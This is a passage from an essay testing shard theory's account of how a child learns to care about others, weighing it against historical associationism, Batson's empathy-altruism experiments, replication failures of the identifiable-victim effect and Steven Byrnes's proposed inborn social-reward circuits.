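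Suppose six-year-old Nora's father is away for a week and the tomato seedlings on his windowsill are drying out. If she waters them now, they will look much the same when he comes back, so he will have nothing to thank her for. A child who wanted his thanks would do better to let them droop and then revive them in front of him. But watering them doesn't prove that Nora cares about her father, because she may just like plants, or her aunt may have a rule about watering. We would learn more by seeing whether she kept watering them after overhearing him say on the phone that he was going to throw them away. If she had been watering them for his sake, she would have little reason to continue.

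Care also comes in degrees. In the worked example with the toy car, Nora ended up with weights of 0.75 on her father's smile and 0.25 on his happiness. Suppose her pull toward a plan is the sum of each weight times the chance of getting that result, and her pull toward carrying on with her game is 0.4. The table compares her with a child who has these weights swapped, when each could do something that is sure to make her father happier.

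| What her father will know | Smile 0.75, happiness 0.25 | Smile 0.25, happiness 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He is watching | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| He has an even chance of finding out, and smiles if he does | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| He will never know | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both children leave their game to help him when he might find out, but only the second does so when he won't. Nora still cares about him somewhat, since she would help in secret if her game were dull enough. So how much a child gives up when she expects nothing in return is a reasonable measure of how much she cares.

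### The argument, premise by premise

To get from a strengthened thought about her father's happiness to care, shard theory needs five premises:

1. Nora's world model can represent how her father is when she can't see him.
2. When she plans, she uses it to predict how he would be after each thing she might do.
3. The strengthened computations favor plans that end with him better off, whether or not she will see the result.
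4. These computations are active when he is absent, and strong enough to win against her other wishes.
5. Once she can reflect on her values, the ones she already has favor keeping this one.

The juice story supports the premises about the world model and planning. A baby who turns around to get a pouch behind her back is already acting on something she can't see. A child who can do this for juice can presumably learn to do it for people once she can represent how they feel.

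Pope and Turner give no argument that the computations would favor the father's happiness when Nora won't see it. The juice story doesn't supply one. The baby's plans there also come to aim at something out of sight, but they still end with sugar on her tongue, so each success strengthens them. A secret kindness brings no smile, so under the Rescorla-Wagner rule it would weaken Nora's concern for her father. The error would be −0.25, and the weight on his happiness would fall by a tenth, to 0.225. Seven secret kindnesses would more than halve the weight. Her concern can last only if her brain doesn't count a missing smile as a disappointment, or if something else keeps rewarding her.

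In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner describes the difference this premise has to explain. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could have a "value-child", who cares about working hard, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only the evaluation-child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. One reader objected that Turner had described the child the mother wants but not how she would get him. Another asked why she wouldn't get an "almost-value-child", who loves difficult things so much that he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner replied to the first reader by pointing to a speculative story about training an AI system to make diamonds. Nora's father has the same problem as the mother, and the theory doesn't predict which kind of child his smiles produce.

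The premise that the computations are active when her father is away also lacks an argument. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt it, since a shard is most active in situations like those that formed it, and Nora's shard formed with her father in the room. Turner does point out that a value can be real without working everywhere. He imagines a liking for candy made up of thousands of small rules, and thinks a person who lost many of them would still like candy. So Nora could forget her father for whole afternoons and still care about him, but not if she forgot him every time he left.

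There is an argument for the premise about reflection, the one about the electrode and the juice. Turner extends it by saying that values also steer what a person thinks about next. His example is a kind man who becomes abusive in one holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house. Similarly, if Nora knew as an adult that she tended to forget people she couldn't see, she might set a reminder to ring her father every Sunday. Reflection could then make up for a shard that is weak when her father is absent, as long as the shard is active when she sets the reminder.

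### Older versions of the argument

Philosophers were making much the same inference in 1731, when the clergyman John Gay published a short dissertation against Francis Hutcheson, who held that people are born with a moral sense and with benevolence. Gay thought both grow out of the pursuit of one's own happiness. In his account, people notice that something brings them pleasure, and they come to connect the idea of it with the idea of pleasure so closely that the connection remains after they have forgotten how it formed. His example was the miser, who at first wants money for what it buys and later wants it for its own sake. Gay said that when someone approves of virtue without seeing any benefit to himself, we may call his approval a habit.

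The physician David Hartley applied this to children in *Observations on Man* (1749). A child gets most of her pleasures in the company of others, and when several children grow up together, whatever makes one of them miserable often makes the rest unhappy too. Kindness later brings her esteem, favors in return and the hope of heaven. These rewards are close to Nora's. They all become associated with the thought of doing good, until a person will accept pain for someone else's sake without expecting a reward from God or man, or even the pleasure of having been kind. Hartley took this as proof that there must be "pure disinterested benevolence".

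John Stuart Mill used the miser again in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to explain how people come to want virtue for itself. He thought they first want it only because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain. He added that the love of money often makes a person harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. The same process of turning a means into an end can produce either love, so a theory of care has to explain why it would make another person's happiness an end.

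Mill also had personal reasons to doubt that such values survive reflection. His father had educated him on Hartley's principles. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened, and realized that he would not. In his *Autobiography* he blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the general good, and he thought the habit of analysis wears away such artificial ties. He recovered and went on working for reform. A memoir written decades later is weak evidence, but it describes someone who examined a value that praise had built and lost it for a time. According to shard theory, his other values should have protected it. Perhaps they eventually did, or perhaps reflection protects only the values a person still feels strongly when he begins to reflect.

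In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport called the change from means to end "functional autonomy", meaning that an adult's motives can continue independently of how they began. In one of his examples, a mother who never wanted her baby looks after it at first because she fears the law and the neighbors' criticism. After enough practice, she finds joy in it. This is a version of Nora's story with a parent in the child's place, and the early rewards and penalties have even less to do with the baby's happiness.

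Allport's theory needs a mechanism, because many habits don't become independent. A rat that presses a lever for food soon stops when the food stops. Critics asked why the mother's devotion should outlast her fear of the neighbors if the rat's habit doesn't outlast the food. Allport offered several suggestions but no rule for predicting which motives last. Shard theory improves on all these writers in one respect, by naming a process, credit assignment, that could strengthen a thought about another person without first making the thought pleasant. But it explains no better than Allport did what keeps the thought strong after the smiles stop.

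### Whether such concern is still selfish

An old objection is that concern learned this way was never about the other person. If Nora learned to help because helping was rewarded, perhaps she still helps for a reward that has only become harder to see. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson, who spent much of his career on this question, quotes the classic statement of this view by the seventeenth-century French writer La Rochefoucauld. He called even the most disinterested love a kind of bargain in which self-love always expects to gain.

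A motive's origin doesn't determine its aim. Evolution gave people an appetite for sugar because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but a child with a lollipop isn't thinking about survival. In the same way, Nora's concern could exist because of rewards to her and still be concern for her father. Feeling good when he recovers doesn't make her concern selfish either. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, pointed out in 1726 that we enjoy getting a thing largely because we already wanted it, so Nora's pleasure would come largely from having wanted her father to be well.

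This reply rebuts a bad argument for selfishness, but it leaves open whether Nora wants her father to be well, or only wants his smile or the warm feeling she gets when she thinks she has helped. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) classifies motives by a person's ultimate goal. Nora's motive is altruistic if she wants her father to be well as an end, whatever she also gains, and egoistic if she wants it as a means to something for herself. An experimenter can test which kind of motive a person has by offering her an easier way to get the same benefit for herself and seeing whether she still helps.

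Batson and colleagues did this in 1981 with 44 female students. Each watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks that she found hard to bear. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape. After two rounds, the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students had learned they could leave then even if they refused, and the others expected to watch all ten rounds. The researchers also made half the students feel more for Elaine by telling them her values and interests were very similar to their own.

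| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% offered to take her place | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly helped when they would otherwise have to watch her suffer, and mostly left when they could. The students who felt more for her helped even when they could leave, so they probably wanted more than an end to their own discomfort. Each group had only eleven women, but Batson's team and others found the same pattern many times using other ways of arousing empathy.

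An easy exit removes only one way a student could benefit from helping. She might also have helped to avoid looking callous, or because she expected to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving. In later experiments, people who felt more empathy still offered more help when nobody could think badly of them for refusing, and when they could easily put the victim out of their minds.

The most useful of these experiments for shard theory concern the reaction itself. In one experiment from *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), participants could help a young woman in need. Some expected to hear afterwards how she was doing, and others knew they would not. If empathic people help in order to share in the victim's joy, they should help mainly when they expect news. In two further experiments, participants learned that a needy person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving,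 then chose whether to get an update. If they wanted to share in the person's joy, they should have wanted the update more when good news was likely. None of the three experiments matched these predictions. Nora faced roughly the same test with her seedlings, and the results suggest that some adults pass it.

In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues questioned whether these people were altruistic. They argued that when we feel for someone, we begin to see part of ourselves in her, so helping her is partly helping ourselves. In their data, empathy no longer predicted helping once they took this sense of oneness into account. Batson's group responded with experiments in which oneness did not explain the helping. The dispute complicates the story about Nora, because she probably has to draw on her own feelings to represent her father's, and we may never be able to separate the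 two completely.

Batson's experiments show what adults want once they feel for someone, but not how they came to be that way. Either smiles in childhood or an inborn response to other people's pain could have made them so. Batson was also cautious about applying his results to children. Replying to a reader on the National Humanities Center site, he agreed that much of their helping probably doesn't come from empathy. He thought such helping might have no altruistic motive, or might have one that comes from another source, though it was less clear to him whether other sources exist. A child who learned through reward to value her father's happiness might be an example of altruism from another source, if anyone could show that she passes Batson's tests.

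### The child in the pond

Even if Nora cares about her father, she may not care about people she never meets. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should give up as much to save a child dying of hunger abroad. Most people who agree about the pond do not make that sacrifice for children abroad.

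Pope and Turner explain this by the situations in which people's concern grew. The rewards that formed Nora's shard came when somebody in front of her was upset and she could help at once. The pond is that kind of situation, with a face, a cry and an obvious thing to do, but a charity's leaflet isn't. Suppose that a child's life has a weight of 10 in someone's decisions and that saving her clothes has a weight of 2. At the pond the shard is fully active, and 10 beats 2. If the leaflet makes the shard only a tenth as active, the pull is 1, and she keeps her money even though she values a child's life as much as before.

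This is a plausible account, but the pond differs from a famine in other ways. The rescuer at the pond is the only person who can help, knows that wading in will work and has to do it just once. Someone reading a leaflet may suspect that the money will never arrive, and knows that another leaflet will come next week. A purely selfless and rational person could respond to some of these differences, so we don't need shards to explain everything about why people respond differently to the two cases.

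The same reasoning could explain why large numbers move people so little. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 when told about 2,000 birds, while other groups offered $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Nora's early rewards came from comforting one person at a time, so nothing trained her shard to respond more strongly to more people. If it responds to "children are dying", the leaflet's pull is still 1 when it describes a hundred children, rather than the 100 it would be if the shard responded to each child separately.

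Shard theory doesn't determine which of these it is, though, and the bird survey suggests a simpler explanation. Few people in the survey can have learned to care about waterfowl from the way the birds reacted to them. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and answer according to how they feel about that image. This would happen however their concern for birds began. People also take account of numbers when they can compare them directly. Hardly anyone would choose to rescue one child rather than a hundred if all of them were calling for help, but a shard that responded only to "someone is in trouble" would not lead people to favor the hundred.

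### One victim with a name

If concern is strongest in situations like those that formed it, people should respond more to one victim with a face and a name than to a statistic. Until recently, the evidence seemed to show that they do. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate part of $5 to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture gave about twice as much as those who read figures about hunger affecting millions of Africans.

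Faces don't easily explain the result of an earlier experiment. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family. Some learned that the charity had already chosen the family, and others that it would choose one later. Neither group learned anything else about the family, but people gave more when it had already been chosen. Donors had no face or name that could make the family resemble someone from their childhood, so the shard explanation would not predict the difference. A defender could say that a particular person, even an unknown one, is more like the people we grew up with than a person still to be picked. That may be true, but I doubt anyone would have predicted the difference from the theory.

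The larger problem is that the effect may not exist. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. Identifying the victim would therefore account for a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much help people gave. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman re-analyzed the same experiments in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also ran their own version of Small and colleagues' Rokia experiment and found no effect.

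Another result that failed to replicate came from Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who reported in 2005 that people would give more to one sick child than to a group of eight, but only if they saw the children's names, ages and pictures. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the pictures nor the size of the group affected how much people said they would give. The later researchers asked participants to imagine donating from $5 they hadn't really earned, which is a poor substitute for a charity appeal, but the original experiment was hypothetical too.

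These results don't refute the account of the pond, because a photograph on a screen is very different from a child in the water. But they do remove a pattern that shard theory would have explained well. Someone who knew only the early experiments could have counted the effect of Rokia's picture as evidence for the theory. After learning of the replications, they can still say that a picture is too unlike a real meeting to activate the shard. If the theory fits both results, neither result is evidence for it.

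### Whether concern widens or narrows with age

In Nora's story, concern spreads outward from her father. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that the circle of moral concern shrinks in several respects during development, although many philosophers and psychologists have pictured it as growing.

In one study, children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether the child's parent, a friend or a stranger had to help. The youngest children in all five countries thought that everyone had to. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only the parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still said that friends and strangers had to help, and those in Uganda said so even more often than the younger ones. In two American studies about distance, younger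 children were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander had to help, whether he was near or far away. Younger children tended to explain that someone was very sad or might have broken a leg, while older ones tended to say that people can choose what they want to do.

Given a choice, American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs or ten pigs rather than one person. Adults saved the person even when the alternative was a hundred dogs.

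If children's concern spreads outward from the people who hugged them, we would expect the youngest to be the most partial to their own families, and these studies found nearly the opposite. But judging what a bystander ought to do isn't the same as caring. A five-year-old who says that everybody must help may be repeating what her teacher says, and she gives up nothing by saying it. Marshall and colleagues studied judgements, and they think the evidence on behavior is too mixed for a firm conclusion. For instance, toddlers readily help strangers, and some studies find that this declines with age, but older children are more willing than younger ones to give stickers to a stranger or to give something up to correct an inequality. Apart from the study in five countries, most of the research comes from Western societies.

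Shard theory could easily accommodate either a shrinking or a growing circle of concern. Animals that have learned to respond to one tone often respond to similar tones at first, and become more selective only when those tones bring nothing. Nora might likewise begin by treating anyone who cries as she treats her father, then narrow her concern as she finds that strangers don't hug her back. But her concern could also widen, since new people bring new rewards. The difference between Germany and Uganda looks more like an effect of what adults teach than of who smiled at whom, and *Shard Theory* does little to explain it. ErisApprentice's 2024 essay *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* compares the theory's emphasis on context with conditioning, and objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which could make what people learn less tied to particular situations. A rule such as "people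 can choose what they want to do" is presumably such an influence.

Pope and Turner's defenders have been fairly open about this flexibility. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, one replied that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. The defender added that the theory doesn't rule out many values, since different histories of reward produce different ones. That is reasonable for a theory of values in general, but it means that the pond, the birds and the five-year-olds who save dogs are weak evidence for the theory, because it would also have fitted the opposite facts.

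If someone said in advance which situations count as similar, we could use childhood histories to test the explanation of the drowning child. Some children have a parent who works abroad, and for years they get many of their smiles and much of their praise through a screen. If concern is strongest in settings like those that formed it, these children should be more willing than others to help someone they see only on a screen, but no more willing to help a stranger standing next to them. If they were more generous to both, or to neither, that would count against the explanation.

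## The rival view: inborn rewards that respond to another person's feelings

In Pope and Turner's story, Nora's concern for her father depends on what she gets back from him. Steven Byrnes, whose essays Pope cites in support of shard theory's picture of the brain, agrees that most of the cortex learns its content after birth. But he thinks people also have inborn circuits that give reward based on what someone else seems to be feeling. When a person Nora likes seems happy, such a circuit gives her reward. When that person seems miserable, it gives her negative reward, which weakens whatever led to it.

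Such a circuit would need information it seems unable to get. When Nora thinks that Sam, the boy at nursery, is sad, her thought is a pattern somewhere in her cortex, and according to information inaccessibility her genes can't encode its location. Byrnes says he spent the equivalent of several years of full-time work preparing to work on this problem. He set out his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

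### How genes could reach a concept they cannot locate

The solution starts with learned predictors, which are small groups of neurons that receive signals from the cortex and learn which of them go with some inborn reaction, such as a racing heart. Each predictor adjusts its connections until its output matches the reaction. Suppose a person's brainstem reacts to skittering shapes. Her predictor will come to respond to the word "spider" too. Its output can set off the inborn reaction, so she gets jittery when someone tells her there is a spider behind her.

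In 2022 Byrnes illustrated the idea with goslings. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to some conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. He guessed that a crude inborn detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, and that a predictor learns what the gosling is seeing when the detector fires. After those hours the predictor stops learning and keeps responding to that particular goose. The gosling's genes contain no description of her and only have to build the detector, the predictor and a connection from the predictor to a circuit that rewards staying close. Byrnes says he knows little about geese, so the example only shows a way genes could produce this attachment.

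Turner's argument from people blind from birth doesn't apply here, because a predictor could find the concept wherever it formed. Voices and touch could train a blind child's predictors.

### The salt-deprived rats

Pope himself raised the best evidence for this route on AXRP, citing *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a 2020 essay that Byrnes has since replaced because of its mistakes. Those mistakes don't undermine the experiment it discusses. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes rats that learned to associate a metal lever with a horrible taste. Whenever the lever came out of the wall and a particular sound played, a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

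After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the lever came out but no salt followed. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They took no more interest than before in another lever that had never predicted anything. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

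The temporal-difference rule can't explain this, because under that rule the lever should have kept its negative value until the rats tasted the salt again and liked it. In Byrnes's explanation, the rats' predictor had learned that the lever meant salt. This prediction never changed, but the inborn circuit's response to it did. Suppose the predictor's output is 0.9, and the circuit multiplies it by −1 when the body has enough salt and by +1 when it doesn't. The lever's value then goes from −0.9 to +0.9 overnight without any new learning. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports a similar change in rats' preferences for places. Rats short of salt preferred a compartment where they had drunk salt water, other rats preferred the one where they had drunk plain water, and both groups switched when the researchers reversed which group was short of salt.

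Pope explains the result in much the same way, through pointers that link inborn signals to the world model. He suggests that an inborn circuit could pick out anger as whatever in the world model goes with both hunger and pain. He doesn't see this as a large departure from reinforcement learning, because he thinks the brain is still selecting behavior that scores well, but on one particular inborn measure, such as saltiness.

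Turner's argument still holds in a weaker form. Nora's genes can't specify in advance where her brain will store the idea of her father's sadness. But they can attach a reward to that idea after she has learned it, provided that something an inborn circuit can detect has trained a predictor to respond to it. So her inborn social rewards need not all be as crude as the reward for a smile. Salt is an easy case because the tongue detects it every time, while death, Turner's standard example, is hard because nobody goes on learning after experiencing it. Another person's sadness is somewhere in between, because Nora has no organ that detects Sam's sadness but her brain can detect her own.

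Rats don't always show this flexibility. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later, when the rats were thirsty and neither device delivered anything, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

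Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the difference may be due to timing. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a compartment and open a flap. He thinks that predictions of bodily reactions fade to almost nothing over a few seconds or a few distracting steps, while the learned estimate of reward extends much further. Consistent with this, Balleine found that opening the flap, the last step before food, depended on how hungry the rats were at the time, even when they had no relevant experience.

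If people are similar, an inborn response to her father's relief would affect Nora most when she sees or vividly imagines that relief. She would need ordinary learned values to carry out a long plan for his benefit.

### From her own distress to an echo of Sam's

Suppose Nora sees Sam fall over and start to cry. In Byrnes's account, crude detectors in her brainstem respond to his face, voice or movements and turn on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". A learned predictor can also turn this signal on when she thinks of Sam and he isn't there.

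Nora's brain also has a predictor for her own distress. It takes its input from the part of her world model that represents her bodily feelings, and it learned from times when she was paying attention to them. Its output is usually trivial, because it predicts that she is upset when she already consciously feels upset.

The signal for thinking of a person draws her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the feelings active in her world model depend on her thoughts about Sam instead of what she actually feels. If she associates crying with being upset, her representation of being upset becomes active and the predictor responds. Because the person signal is on at the same moment, an inborn circuit can treat that response as a sign of how Sam feels.

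Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he thinks even that name may be too grand for an association between a crying boy and the idea of distress. Nora doesn't need to take Sam's point of view or feel any pain in her own knee. This requires much less than remembering that someone else likes broccoli, so the echo could begin before the representation of feelings that shard theory's story depends on.

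The predictor has to stop learning while the echo lasts. Otherwise, because the idea of distress often occurs when nothing is wrong with Nora, the predictor would gradually stop responding to Sam. So Nora must also have an inborn mechanism that switches the learning off at the right moments. Byrnes lists several possible mechanisms and says he doesn't know which is right.

To turn the echo into reward, he adds two more signals. One represents how far Nora regards Sam as a friend or an enemy. The other is her own arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to her. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple version of it would be:

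reward = a × f × p

Here p is the pleasure or displeasure that Sam seems to feel, from −1 to 1. The friend signal f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and the arousal a runs from 0 to 1. If Sam seems very upset (−0.8), Nora quite likes him (0.5) and she is moderately aroused (0.5), she gets a reward of −0.2. If he is a boy who bites her, f might instead be −0.5, and the same distress would give her +0.2, so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

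Byrnes thinks people come to count as friends partly because good things happen around them, for instance when they provide food. So hugs and smiles would still matter in Nora's childhood. In his account they help determine whom she cares about, whereas in shard theory they have to explain why she cares about anyone.

### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, two of which concern friends. He calls the reward Sympathy Reward when the friend isn't thinking about Nora and Approval Reward when the friend is. The other two concern enemies and lead people to enjoy an enemy's suffering or to pick fights.

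Approval Reward is an ingenious explanation of how genes could make approval rewarding without an inborn way to detect it. Byrnes thinks the circuit responds most strongly when someone turns to Nora and makes eye contact, and at that moment the person is nearly always thinking about her. If her father is pleased just then, he is usually pleased with her, so she learns to want him to be pleased with her.

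This raises the credit problem again in a different form. When Nora's blanket cheers Sam up, he is probably looking at her, so the reward could strengthen her wish for him to feel better or her wish for him to like her. Byrnes expects the balance to vary between people. Someone who reacts weakly to a voice across the room but strongly to eye contact would grow up caring more about being admired than about other people's happiness.

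Approval also has to come from someone who already approves of kindness. A reader made a similar point about social norms in the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), which deals with this reward. The reader thought approval could keep people enforcing a norm, but something else must have got them started. Byrnes accepted this as good pushback and suggested that the first such patterns had non-social causes.

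Sympathy Reward would also explain why a secret kindness needn't weaken Nora's concern. Byrnes thinks believing a friend is happy can trigger the inborn reward, even if the friend is far away. When Nora waters the seedlings and pictures her father better off, she gets a real reward, so her wish to help him doesn't fade.

But the circuit responds only to how someone seems to feel. Byrnes says it can't respond directly to what the person knows or sees. So it can't directly reward Nora for wanting what is best for her father over the coming months. He acknowledges that sympathy could lead people to make someone feel better now even if it causes trouble later, or even to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops them. This circuit, like smiles, would therefore not be enough for care in the sense of concern for wellbeing.

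### A child who goes on crying

Suppose Nora offers Sam her blanket, but he pushes it away and keeps crying. The teacher is busy and doesn't notice. Eventually Nora wanders off to the sandpit and forgets about him. The table compares the rewards in the two accounts, using the figures above.

| What happens | Shard theory, with rewards for smiles, hugs and praise | Byrnes's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
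| Sam starts crying | No reward | −0.2 |
| Nora offers the blanket and he keeps crying | No reward, though she expected some | Still −0.2 |
| She goes to the sandpit and forgets him | No reward from Sam | 0 |

In shard theory, the missing smile counts as a disappointment if comforting has usually worked before. Credit assignment would then weaken whatever led Nora to offer the blanket, including any thought of making Sam feel better. A few more failures like this could lead her to stop comforting others altogether.

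In Byrnes's account, she also learns that the blanket doesn't help. But Sam's distress is unpleasant for her every time, whether or not she acts, so she still wants it to end even when her attempts fail. That gives her a reason to try something else, such as fetching the teacher.

But Nora also has a reason to leave. Going to the sandpit takes her from −0.2 to 0, which is as much relief as she would get if Sam calmed down. Byrnes recognizes this problem and says the interesting puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. His suggestions include the pleasure of imagining that others admire one's compassion, an anxiety that makes it hard to look away, and love. A two-year-old is unlikely to imagine how compassionate she looks, so anxiety and love probably matter more for Nora. Batson's experiment with Elaine suggests that something outweighs the relief of leaving in adults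 too.

### Hoffman's conditioned distress

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Martin Hoffman began developing a theory of empathy that needs fewer inborn parts. One of its mechanisms is simple association. A baby hears herself cry whenever she is in distress, so the sound of crying becomes linked with feeling bad. When another child cries, the sound is similar enough to upset her. Later, a girl who once cut her finger may feel distress when she sees blood on someone else's. Hoffman thought that this distress turns partly into concern for the other person as the child comes to understand that the trouble is not her own. He thought that imitating facial expressions also contributes to empathy, as does imagining oneself in another's place in older children.

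In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes argues against a similar modern idea, which Beren Millidge proposed in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Millidge proposed that the brain represents "I am happy" and "he is happy" in similar ways, so its learned estimate of reward should spill over from one to the other, and empathy would need no special circuit. Byrnes replies that the spillover wouldn't last. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta because the two look alike, but her first bite would correct that expectation.

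The same objection applies to conditioned distress. Suppose that another child's cry starts with a value of −0.6 for Nora because it resembles her own. If nothing bad happens when she hears it, and each occasion corrects half the error, the value shrinks to −0.3, then −0.15, and about −0.02 after five occasions. For Hoffman's account to work, something must keep the association from fading. One possibility is that the learning switches off, as it does in Byrnes's account.

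Another possibility is that other people's distress predicts trouble for the child. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that this could happen in a social species whose young can't look after themselves. Byrnes answered that children would drop such a lesson when they grew up. As a child he was forbidden to drive, and he started as soon as he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' wellbeing even while they still depend on them. The reader replied that being nice to people, unlike keeping to a childhood bedtime, still benefits a person in almost every setting.

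This exchange matters for shard theory too, because Nora's concern for her father also began with rewards she might outgrow. The reader is probably right that friendliness keeps bringing rewards. But if concern lasts only because of those rewards, it should fail where there are none, such as when nobody will find out who helped.

### Where the predictions differ

Pope, Turner, Byrnes and Hoffman don't state most of the predictions in this table, but these predictions follow fairly directly from the mechanisms. The shard theory column assumes that the child's inborn social rewards come only from contact, smiles and approval, and the last column assumes association without Hoffman's other mechanisms.

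| Situation | Shard theory | Byrnes | Conditioned distress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comforting has never earned the child a smile, hug or praise | She has little wish to comfort | She still wants her friends to feel better | Crying still upsets her |
| A friend smiles, but she knows he is sad | The smile rewards her | She still finds his sadness unpleasant | The smile probably calms her |
| She helps a friend who will never know | Her wish to help gets weaker | Believing he is happier rewards her | Her distress eases if the signs of his trouble stop |
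| A child she thinks of as an enemy cries | Her reaction depends on what such crying has led to before | She is pleased | She is upset, as by any crying |
| She was born unable to feel pain | She can still learn to comfort people in pain | She has no pain of her own to echo, so she responds less to theirs | Cries of pain upset her less |

Byrnes's circuit responds to what Nora believes about her father's feelings, so it avoids the unlikely result of the toy-car example, where polite smiles taught her to value smiles over happiness. The friend with the false smile is probably the most useful case for testing this difference. Researchers could let a child see Sam lose his favorite toy and then put on a smile for her. If she stopped trying to help him when he smiled, even though she could say that he was still sad, that would favor shard theory.

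In the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes also attributed sociopathy mostly to weak sympathy and approval rewards. This explanation is more specific than a weak response to smiles, but nobody has measured either reward.

Pope and Turner could accept the circuit and keep most of their theory. They never gave a full list of inborn rewards, and credit assignment would still have to build Nora's habits and plans out of moments of sympathy. They would mainly have to give up the idea that her care begins with the smile.

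### How far anyone has found the circuits

Robinson and Berridge found that when the lever appeared to the salt-deprived rats, a marker of recent nerve-cell activity was 1,700% above normal in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Nobody has comparable brain evidence for a circuit that turns Sam's distress into a reward for Nora.

Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the echo, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite, which he calls oversimplified at best. He is most precise about the location of arousal control, which he assigns to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem. He guesses that the signal for thinking of a person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He writes of the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies, "I don't know. Probably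 medial hypothalamus somewhere." The hypothalamus is small and deep in the brain, so ordinary brain scans can hardly show what its parts are doing.

Animal studies don't settle the question either. Rats will free another rat from a restraint, but only if they are on friendly terms with its kind, as we would expect if they had the friend signal. But Byrnes concedes that the rats might not have his circuit. A happy rat might instead make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding, which would be the rat equivalent of Pope and Turner's smile detector.

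His theory is also flexible in ways that make it hard to refute. One reader asked how it could explain compassion for a wounded enemy, given that the circuit should produce pleasure at his pain. Byrnes replied that a person can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what she is paying attention to. The reader found this sensible but said Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes has also changed his mind about envy, which he no longer thinks is a social instinct. The May 2026 version of his 2024 paper still has "a sketch" in its title, and in June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier related essay, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

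The same reader proposed several experiments, such as varying how many people in an audience look at a speaker and measuring the speaker's stage fright. Byrnes doubted that such studies were worth doing, because he could imagine explaining either result. He would rather researchers find the inborn face detector in an animal's brainstem, see which cell groups it connects to, and study these one by one to find the signal for thinking of another member of the species. If they found it, they would still have to show that the signal leads to reward when the other animal feels better.

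## What studies of young children show

If shard theory is right about care, a child should come to care about other people after they have rewarded her for treating them well, and children who get more of these rewards should usually care more. A child's early kindness should also depend on the smiles and thanks it brings, and only later continue without them. Byrnes's account differs mainly on how care begins. If babies have an inborn reward that responds to other people's feelings, a baby could be upset by someone's distress before she had ever comforted anybody.

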